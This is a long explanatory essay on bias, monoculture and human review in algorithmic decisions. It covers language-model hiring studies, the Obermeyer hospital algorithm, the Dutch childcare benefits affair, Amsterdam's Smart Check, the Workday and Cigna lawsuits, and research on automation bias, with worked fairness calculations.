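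Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, a task much closer to a judgement-type decision. They then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. If every employer used the same model, three-quarters would get none, because all 20 would interview the same people. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

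The results changed when Kim and colleagues simulated a whole job market, with 30 employers who each hired one person. Among the arrangements that used language models, employers did worst when they all shared one model, because the most suitable applicants were less likely to find a job. Employers did best with the latest model from each company. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Under a single model, applicants who found a job were more likely to get one they preferred, because the favoured candidates had offers from every employer and could choose.

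### The case against worrying about monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan, one of whom helped write the 2021 model, argue that critics have exaggerated the danger. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and others had warned that a shared algorithm would keep some people from getting any job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of people without a job depends on the number of jobs. If there are 100 candidates and 90 vacancies, ten people will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. The candidate a firm ranks second can expect an offer from the next firm, because the top candidate has already taken a job.

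Different people may still lose out, and similar models may exclude some groups more than others. But Hedden and Raghavan show that using different models does not automatically protect anyone. If every firm's model ranks a candidate second, and each ranks a different person first, that candidate never gets a job.

They also question Creel's focus on who gets past the automated screening. In their view, an interview that doesn't lead to a job is often worth little, so what matters is who is eventually hired. If so, the 20 per cent without interviews in Kim and colleagues' simulation are a weaker objection than they seem. This reply is less convincing for someone like Behm, to whom it matters a great deal whether he is the one who keeps being rejected. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm would update its rankings as candidates gained experience or qualifications, but that would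 not have helped Behm if the algorithm was reacting to a lasting health condition.

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several independent algorithms contain more information about the candidates than one algorithm of the same quality. They suggest recovering it by combining the algorithms, for example by averaging their scores. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, the combined algorithm chose the best workers, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. They concede that combining may be impractical, since someone has to collect all the data and build all the models first. Kim and colleagues' measurements suggest a further limit, because averaging removes independent errors but not the ones that the models share.

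Hedden and Raghavan are most persuaded by the objection that a shared system may stop learning. If a good candidate does badly in her first few appearances, a shared ranking can push her so far down that nobody tries her again, and the system never collects the evidence that would correct the ranking. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups of users who each take whichever option looks best to them are more likely to identify the best option than one group that shares everything. Large platforms already show some lower-ranked results to test them, which reduces the problem.

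Their reply about exclusion relies on competition for a fixed number of places, and they acknowledge that it does not cover every field. For example, every film festival could give its prize to the same actor. Moderation and fraud detection have no fixed number of places either. A platform does not have to keep a certain number of posts up, so an innocent post that one platform removes gains no advantage on the next. If five platforms each wrongly remove 1 per cent of innocent posts and their errors are independent, an innocent post submitted to all five has a one in 10 billion chance of being removed from all of them. If they all use the same model, the chance is one in 100.

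## How group bias arises and spreads

Group bias is a difference in how a system treats groups, or in how often it errs on them, that the merits do not justify. It arises when the same error repeatedly affects people who have something in common, such as nationality or age. It can occur without anyone intending it, and removing group membership from the data may not prevent it. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of a parole tool whose developers remove ethnic origin but keep the number of previous offences, which may already reflect biased policing.

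### Predicting a stand-in

Developers can train a program only on outcomes that somebody recorded. American health systems wanted to find the patients who most needed extra nursing care, but no database recorded need. Insurance records showed what each patient cost, so developers trained their software to predict cost instead.

Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared one such program's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

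The program did not use race, but it reproduced a racial difference in spending. Because of unequal access to care, less is spent on a Black patient than on an equally sick White patient. Black patients in the sample cost an average of 8,442 dollars a year and had 1.90 active illnesses, compared with 7,540 dollars and 1.20 illnesses for White patients. That is about 4,400 dollars per illness for Black patients and 6,300 for White patients, a rough comparison because some illnesses cost far more than others.

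To estimate the effect on admissions, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the gap in health disappeared. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The team later worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the disparity by 84 per cent.

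Testing the program against recorded costs would not have revealed the problem, and more cost data would have made the program better at predicting the wrong thing. Adding inputs can also make predictions of the true outcome worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, a 2024 paper that re-examines the hospital case, shows that a developer should leave out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it rises with the stand-in but falls with the true outcome. A similar problem arises when courts use arrests as a stand-in for crime. People in a heavily policed district are more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour, so adding a home address can improve predictions of arrest while making predictions of crime worse.

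### Missing outcomes and thin data

The value of even a well-chosen target may be known for only some people. A welfare office doesn't learn whether a claimant it never investigated was cheating, just as a lender doesn't learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 claimants, 50 of whom commit fraud. Officials investigate 400 people in the first group and 100 in the second, chosen at random, and find 20 and 5 cases. If a developer treats everyone else as honest, fraud looks four times as common in the first group. Training the program only on investigated claimants would fix this, because the rate among them is 5 per cent in both groups. But officials seldom choose at random. If they investigate the first group on a hunch and the second only on strong evidence, the rate of proven fraud among those investigated will be higher in the second group,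 and the program may score its members as riskier. It is therefore hard to tell from the records alone which group the bias harms.

Group bias can also arise from a lack of data. A classifier trained on few examples of a language or dialect makes more mistakes on it, but these may barely affect the overall error rate. If a classifier has an error rate of 2 per cent on English and 12 per cent on other languages, and English makes up 95 per cent of the test set, the overall rate is 2.5 per cent. The Oversight Board warned companies against relying on English benchmarks or on combined tests in which English is overrepresented.

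Developers of multilingual models say that what a model learns from widely used languages can make up for a lack of text in others. That may work for obvious scams, which look similar everywhere. The Board was less sure about humour and cultural references. It asked how well a model trained mainly on machine-translated English could handle them in Amharic, which tens of millions of people speak in Ethiopia. More Amharic text would help only if people who understand the references label it.

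### Decisions that become training data

A biased decision can become a training example for the next version of the program. Suppose a welfare office can carry out 1,000 investigations a year and divides them between two groups in proportion to the fraud it found in each the year before. The true fraud rate is 5 per cent in both groups. If the first year's split is 600 to 400, investigators find 30 cases in one group and 20 in the other. The split therefore stays at 600 to 400 in later years, apart from chance variation, and each year's case counts seem to confirm that the first group commits more fraud.

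The gap grows if the office concentrates on the group with more known fraud. If 80 per cent of the investigations went to that group, the office would find 40 cases there and 10 in the other group. More years of data would not reveal the mistake, since the office's own choices produced the data. The office could find it by choosing some investigations at random, which would measure the rate of fraud in each group regardless of earlier suspicion. Officials would then have to spend time on people they have no reason to suspect.

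In moderation, similarly, if reviewers wrongly remove posts in a dialect and engineers use those removals as labels, the next classifier will tend to rate posts in that dialect as more likely to break the rules. Fewer of them then stay up, and unless users appeal successfully, nothing in the records shows that the removals were wrong.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model, trained on past cases, to choose which childcare benefit applications to check more closely. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the applications with the highest scores went to an official, who got no explanation of why they scored high. The official therefore did not know whether an applicant's nationality had contributed to the score.

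A false positive could do a family great harm, because for years the tax authority demanded back the whole benefit if parents could not document part of their claim. A family that had received 12,000 euros and could not prove that it had paid its own 300-euro contribution might have to repay all 12,000. Tens of thousands of parents got into trouble, and many lost savings, jobs or homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for this and other misuse of nationality data.

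The model caused only part of this. Officials also singled out parents by hand, sometimes everyone who used a suspected childcare agency, and the repayment rule came from people's reading of the law. There would still have been a scandal without the model. But the model applied one assumption about foreigners to a very large number of applications, and the officials who saw only the score could not question that assumption.

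### When fairness measures conflict

Removing nationality from such a model is an obvious improvement, but it does not settle what would make the model fair. Suppose a program flags claims for investigation in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 20 per cent of claims are wrong, and in group B, 5 per cent. Precision and recall are both 80 per cent in each group, so the program seems to treat the two groups alike.

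| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 200 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Missed | 40 | 10 |
| Innocent people flagged | 40 | 10 |
| Innocent people in total | 800 | 950 |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 5.0% | 1.05% |

If a system has the same precision and recall for two groups, its false positive rate in each group is proportional to π/(1 − π), where π is the group's base rate. With base rates of 20% in group A and 5% in group B, π/(1 − π) is 0.25 for group A and about 0.053 for group B. An innocent person in group A is therefore nearly five times as likely to face an investigation as an innocent person in group B.

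Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general result of this kind for scores. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated in each group.
- Those who do not qualify have the same average score, x, in both groups.
- Those who do qualify have the same average score, y, in both groups.

If the scores are calibrated, they add up within each group to the number of its members who qualify. Per person, that gives

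(1 − π)x + πy = π.

For group A this is 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2, or 4x + y = 1. For group B it is 0.95x + 0.05y = 0.05, or 19x + y = 1. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 15x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the program predicts perfectly, giving every innocent person 0 and every guilty person 1. Better engineering cannot remove this conflict, and people who review cases face it too.

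A dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, made the problem of group bias famous. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5 per cent of White defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both claims were broadly correct, which was possible because recorded reoffending rates differed between the two groups.

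### Which measure should give way

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that calibration is the only common statistical measure of fairness that a perfectly fair program must satisfy. In a simplified version of his example, everyone holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and a program uses that number as its prediction. In one room, half the coins are marked 0.8 and half 0.2, while in another all are marked 0.2. Nobody is treated unfairly, but one measure of error, the average predicted chance of heads among people whose coins land tails, is 0.32 in the first room and 0.20 in the second.

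The argument is convincing for coins, because the marks are correct and nobody is to blame for them. The same can't be assumed of welfare and police records. In the investigation example above, the records showed a higher rate of fraud in one group only because officials had investigated that group more often. A score can be perfectly calibrated to such records and still be unfair. The hospital program had the same weakness, because a score that predicts cost equally well for both groups underestimates how sick Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues also used calibration as their main test, but they calibrated against health rather than cost.

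Other fairness measures also have problems. Demographic parity requires the program to select equal shares of each group, even if their base rates differ. American employment guidance uses a looser version, the 80 per cent rule. If 25 per cent of women get offers and that is the highest rate of any group, at least 20 per cent of men should get them too. Kusner and Loftus note that parity makes little sense for arrests for violent crime, since men commit far more of it. Equality of opportunity requires equal recall. For example, among applicants who would repay a loan, the program must approve the same share of disabled and non-disabled people. But if employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer of them can repay, and this measure does not account for that.

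When a flag leads to an accusation, the case for giving priority to the false positive rate is strong, because false positives harm innocent people and records of past guilt are often unreliable. But making the rates equal is not always an improvement. An agency could lower the threshold for group B until the program flagged 5 per cent of innocent people there, the same rate as in group A. If recall rose to 90 per cent, the program would flag 45 wrong claims and about 48 innocent people, and precision in group B would fall to 49 per cent. Nobody in group A would be better off. Raising the threshold for group A would protect its innocent members but miss more wrong claims. The law also forbids such adjustments in some fields. For example, the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores on job tests by race or sex.

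A more accurate program makes the choice less difficult. At 95 per cent precision and recall, the false positive rates in the example fall to 1.25 and 0.26 per cent. The ratio between them stays the same, but the gap shrinks from about four percentage points to about one.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid the mistakes of the childcare affair when it built Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025 in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. The city chose a type of model that people could inspect. The model used 15 inputs and left out nationality, gender, age and obvious stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The city also consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients,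 and the council opposed the project.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations. In their tests, it wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, even though nationality was not an input. They corrected this by giving some of the training cases more weight. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications, and it instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also marked more applications for investigation than caseworkers did and was not clearly better at finding the right ones. The city abandoned the model after the trial.

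The reweighting had worked on old cases, but new applicants were evidently different enough that it failed on them. The pilot was also too small to measure bias precisely. If the 1,600 applicants had split evenly into two groups with error rates near 10 per cent, the city could have reliably detected only a gap of about four percentage points or more. Opponents can fairly point out that a careful, well-funded attempt failed. But the city found the bias before putting the model into full use, whereas the Dutch tax authority used its model for years.

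### One bias instead of many

Prejudice among officials and employers varies. In a large American study from 2022 that used fictitious applications, employers were on average 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact Black applicants than White ones, and the gap differed greatly between employers. A Black applicant who met a prejudiced recruiter at one firm might be treated fairly at the next. If one program replaces the recruiters, the applicant loses that chance, even if the program is less biased than the worst of them.

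The same concentration makes the bias measurable. Suppose a system errs on 1.0 per cent of cases in one group and 1.2 per cent in another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none, a tester needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

labelled cases in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. That comes to about 43,000 per group.

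An official who decides ten cases a day, 220 days a year, would take 39 years to decide 86,000, so no auditor could establish a difference this small in one person's work. A large platform handles that many cases in minutes, but people still have to label them, which would take about 1,400 hours at a minute each. The labelling is worthwhile because an error rate 0.2 percentage points higher means 200,000 more errors in 100 million cases from the second group.

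### Exclusion by similar language models

When many employers use similar models, a problem called algorithmic monoculture, the same bias can also affect applicants at one firm after another. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) measured this with ten language models from ten developers. The paper tested each model in its base version, which has only learned from large amounts of text, and after post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and give useful answers.

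Researchers gave each model a vacancy and two invented but realistic candidates, and asked it to choose one to call back. They then changed one candidate's name to suggest that the person was Black or White and male or female, and changed the graduation date to suggest an age under 35 or over 45. The rest of the profile stayed the same. With 760 vacancies in 76 occupations, eight versions of each candidate and 20 repetitions, each model made 121,600 choices.

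Post-training improved the models by making their choices depend more on how well skills, job titles and degrees matched the vacancy, but it also lowered the callback rate for older candidates by 3.6 percentage points. The rate fell in eight of the ten models, and after post-training all ten preferred younger candidates, by between 1.2 and 12.7 points. Most of them slightly favoured Black and female candidates.

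Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time.

| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

If the ten models had made unrelated choices at even odds, about 1 per cent of candidates would have been excluded. The actual figure was 17.3 per cent, and most of the difference came from the models agreeing about qualifications. That agreement is not in itself unfair, since ten competent recruiters would also agree about weak candidates. The evidence of bias comes from candidates who were identical apart from name and graduation date. After post-training, the older versions were excluded 20.1 per cent of the time and the younger ones 14.5 per cent. An employer that tested only its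 own model might find a modest age bias but could not tell that its competitors' models shared it.

The size of the gap in this study may not carry over to actual hiring. The models were small enough to run on a single processor, the profiles were structured lists rather than full résumés, and employers may use models quite differently. An earlier graduation date on an otherwise identical profile may also suggest a slower career, whereas a real older applicant would often have more experience to show. It is harder to dismiss the finding that models from ten developers were biased in the same direction. In one model family whose intermediate versions were public, the age bias came mainly from training on example answers, the stage that also most improved the model's selection.

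### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

A manager who rejects an applicant because of her age can give another reason, and may believe it. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make such discrimination easier to detect. They distinguish the program that scores applicants from the process of building it, in which people choose the outcome to predict, the inputs and the training data, and can leave a record of those choices. An investigator can also rerun the finished program on the same application with one detail changed, a test that can't be done on a manager's past decision.

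The argument explicitly depends on the law requiring organisations to keep these records and let investigators use them. In the hospital study, Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to the choice of cost as the target because they had the program's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. They pointed out that most large algorithms are proprietary and that outsiders can usually only guess at how bias arises. Experiments that change one detail, such as a name, can also underestimate discrimination because, as Kusner and Loftus note, few other aspects of ethnicity are easy to change.

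### Mobley v. Workday

In the largest American case on the subject, Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says that employers using its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours. Workday denies discriminating. It told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its tools consider only job qualifications and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

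Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination in 2024 but let Mobley argue that the tools had a disparate impact, meaning that they disadvantaged protected groups regardless of intent. In May 2025 she allowed lawyers to notify other applicants over 40 that they could join the age claim. She considered the claims suitable for joint treatment at that early stage, although employers had used the tools in different ways (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reported that more than 15,000 people had joined by October 2026.

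In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify much larger classes for race, sex, age and disability. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday applied common screening logic across its customers, so a court can decide once for everyone whether that logic discriminates. They cite rejection rates that differ from the expected outcome by more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women.

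Such figures practically rule out chance, but they do not show how large the difference is. If two groups had 500,000 applicants each and employers rejected about 90 per cent of them, a gap of 1.1 percentage points between the groups' rejection rates would amount to 18 standard deviations. With 5,000 applicants in each group, the gap would have to be nearly 11 points. A gap also does not by itself show that the software caused it, since the groups may have applied for different jobs.

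On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin not to certify the classes and to break up the group bringing the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments. Two different companies built the three features in dispute, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail everywhere, so similar reports from both sets of employers do not show that the rejection rates were equal.

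Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained from the company contain no ages. If so, the age claim, which over 15,000 people have joined, is the one that lacks statistical evidence. Leaving age out of the data may keep a program from using it directly, but it also makes age bias much harder to prove. An expert could try to estimate ages from graduation dates, as Bone and colleagues assumed recruiters would.

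Lin has not ruled on whether the software discriminates, and she will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Such lawsuits are rare, possibly because many applicants do not know that employers use AI, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective*, a translated Reuters report. If Lin breaks up the age group, its members could still sue individually. But even someone with 100 rejections has far too few applications to show a small statistical bias, and would need the records of thousands of other applicants or access to the program.

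## Human review of individual decisions

Organisations often respond to concerns about error and bias by promising that a person will check the program's decisions. The number of people this takes is

reviewers = N × s × t / h,

where N is the number of decisions a day, s is the share that people review, t is the time per case and h is the productive hours each reviewer works in a day. If a platform makes a billion decisions a day and sends 1 per cent of them to people for one minute each, the reviews take about 167,000 hours, or some 28,000 reviewers working six productive hours every day. With 220 working days a year per person, the platform would have to employ about 46,000.

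| Share reviewed | Time per case | Reviewers at work each day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 minute | 2,800,000 |
| 1% | 1 minute | 28,000 |
| 1% | 10 seconds | 4,600 |
| 0.1% | 10 minutes | 28,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 minute | 2,800 |

At a wage of 15 dollars an hour, one-minute reviews of 1 per cent of cases would cost about 900 million dollars a year. A platform can save money by reviewing fewer cases or by spending less time on each. Outsiders will find shorter reviews harder to notice than fewer reviews, because a record that a person reviewed a case does not usually show how long the review took.

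### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In many American states, a doctor has to review a health insurance claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. Doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents described in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023). That is about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at the same pace.

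The system, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compared the test or treatment on a claim with the diagnosis and flagged combinations that Cigna did not accept. Doctors then signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files, so 1.2 seconds is an average over each batch.

Comparing two codes is routine, but whether a particular patient needed a test is a judgement-type decision. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, which a blood test confirmed. Cigna refused to pay for the $350 test, saying it was not "medically necessary". His symptoms were relevant to whether he needed the test, but former employees told Rucker and colleagues that the doctors who signed such rejections saw no patient records.

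Cigna said at the time that it had created the system to speed up approval of claims for certain routine screenings. Its doctors also had time targets for cases outside PxDx. PNHP, a physicians' organisation that republished a later ProPublica report, gives the targets shown on the company's dashboards in early 2022: four minutes for a prior authorisation, which is approval in advance for an expensive procedure or drug, and four and a half minutes for a decision on discharge from hospital. Four minutes is 200 times as long as the average PxDx review, but Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her that they could not do a good job in that time.

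A time target can also affect what reviewers decide, because accepting the program's answer is usually quicker than reversing it. Suppose accepting takes one minute, and reversing takes eight because the reviewer has to read the file and write down reasons. A target of two minutes per case on average leaves time to reverse one case in seven, however many of the program's answers are wrong.

### The lawsuits against Cigna

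Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue. Courthouse News reported that he dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the terms of their insurance plans that entitled them to the money. He allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to act in the patients' interests, and he let some of the patients also continue under California's unfair competition law.

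On the breach of duty, the patients alleged that Cigna let the program decide whether care was necessary, as long as a medical director pushed the button. Drozd concluded that reading the plan to allow this would conflict with its plain language and be an abuse of discretion. A judge has to assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so Drozd made no finding about what Cigna had done. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions had broken the federal law on employee benefits and that PxDx is an "algorithm".

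By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides were sharing witness interviews with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. On 30 October the patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff (2026) in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. Under the timetable both sides proposed, Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request. The trial is set for 30 November 2027 under the existing schedule.

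### Automation bias, anchoring and rare errors

A machine's answer can influence the person checking it, so giving reviewers more time would not solve every problem with review. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In a related effect, anchoring, a number that someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Similarly, a reviewer who would have given a risk score of 0.4 on her own may see the machine's score of 0.9, consider it too high and settle on 0.7.

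Attention also lapses when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who handles 360 cases a day from a program with a 1 per cent error rate will see three or four errors daily. If engineers cut the error rate to 0.1 per cent, she will see about one every three days and may become worse at noticing them.

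Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias among 27 radiologists in 2023. The radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were correct about 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 45 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

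Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found nearly the opposite problem in an experiment with 180 radiologists, also published in 2023. Showing the radiologists an AI system's predictions for chest X-rays did not improve their diagnoses on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own opinions. Giving them the patient's clinical history did improve the diagnoses.

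The radiologists also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although they and the program were examining the same image. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray leads both a radiologist and a program to put the chance of disease at 70 per cent, starting from even odds. If the two opinions were independent, combining them would give

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.84.

But if both rest on the same shadow, the second opinion adds almost nothing and the chance is still about 70 per cent.

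These two studies are consistent, because people can give too much weight to bad suggestions and too little to good ones if they can't tell which is which. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to use the predictions better, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the program, and only rarely to a radiologist who sees the program's answer.

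### Risk scores in the hands of the public

Ben Green and Yiling Chen reported an early test of human oversight in 2019. They recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read descriptions of 25 real American defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss a court date or be rearrested if released before trial. One group also saw a risk score from a program. The researchers knew what the defendants had gone on to do, so they could score every estimate.

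People who saw a program's risk score for a defendant made better estimates than those who did not, but they did worse than the program alone. They were poor at judging how accurate they or the program had been. Seeing the score raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for White defendants. A program could therefore give two defendants the same score and still contribute to unequal decisions through the people who use it.

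In a second paper that year, Green and Chen added loan decisions and tried several ways of presenting the score. Some improved accuracy, but none led people to rely more on the program when it performed better. The participants were members of the public, so judges or loan officers might do better. But the judges in the bail research released high-risk people accused of minor offences, so professional experience does not remove every bias.

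### Confirmation bias in people who check language models

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people who check a language model's answers. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In the first of two studies, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 per cent of the time on such questions. The researchers told them the model was usually but not always correct. Participants gave a probability for each answer before and after talking to the model. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

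Reading both sets of arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. For example, a drop of 3 percentage points in accuracy on the questions that the model got right would cancel out a gain of 9 points on the quarter that it got wrong. The method might still be worthwhile where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

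In the second study, people received long answers from the model and could check the claims online. One group also had the model's guidance on how to do this. Afterwards, both groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Extra checking can therefore make a reviewer more confident without making her more likely to find the error.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an experiment from 2022 in which people working with a language model had done better than people or the model alone. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. If someone knows 30 per cent of the answers and the model is right on 75 per cent of the others, this strategy gives

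0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 82.5 per cent.

Together, the person and the model do better than either alone, even though the person has caught no mistakes on the questions she needed help with. This advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models, so these studies are better evidence of how people behave than of how often current models are wrong.

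### When review removes more errors than it adds

Let e be the program's error rate, c the share of its errors that a reviewer catches, and w the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. After review, the error rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

Review reduces errors only if ec > (1 − e)w, which rearranges to

e > w / (c + w).

The table shows what happens to 10,000 decisions if a reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly reverses 2 per cent of correct decisions.

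| Program's error rate | Errors before review | Errors the reviewer misses | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 238 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 160 | 960 |

This reviewer adds more errors than she removes when the program's error rate is below about 3.2 per cent. If the program is right 99 per cent of the time, she more than doubles its errors, even though she decides most cases correctly. An organisation may still want her to review decisions if the errors she adds do much less harm than those she removes, for instance if she only reviews bans and her mistakes leave a few rule-breakers on the platform.

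Experimental results broadly fit this calculation. Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Reviewers seem most useful when they have information that the program lacks. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the county's program to show staff some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could not have known about the fault, but they had access to the call and other records.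 The officials in the Dutch childcare affair received a score with no explanation, so they had much less information to judge by.

Having reviewers decide before they see the program's answer can also help. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other designs that made people think before accepting an AI system's advice about food. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them least. Deciding first also takes longer, because the reviewer cannot use the program's answer as a shortcut. An employer with a backlog therefore has reasons to avoid these designs.

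### Referring the least certain cases

The error-rate calculation suggests sending people the cases that the program is most likely to get wrong. Deferral does this automatically. The two thresholds described earlier choose cases by the cost of each outcome. A simple version of deferral that starts from the number of reviewers available works as follows:

1. The program estimates the probability p that a case belongs to the category.
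2. It takes the larger of p and 1 − p as its confidence. A case with p = 0.5 has the lowest possible confidence, and cases near 0 or 1 have the highest.
3. It ranks the cases by confidence.
4. It sends the least certain ones to people, up to the number they can review.
5. It decides the rest itself.

In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and rejected cases for machines that read printed characters. The next table gives invented error rates for a million decisions.

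| Program's confidence | Cases | Program's error rate | Reviewers' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20,000 | 40% | 15% |
| Medium | 80,000 | 10% | 8% |
| High | 900,000 | 0.5% | 1% |

From these figures one can work out how many errors remain at each level of review.

| Share referred | Errors left per million | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,500 | 2.05% |
| 2% (low confidence) | 15,500 | 1.55% |
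| 10% (low and medium) | 13,900 | 1.39% |
| 100% | 18,400 | 1.84% |

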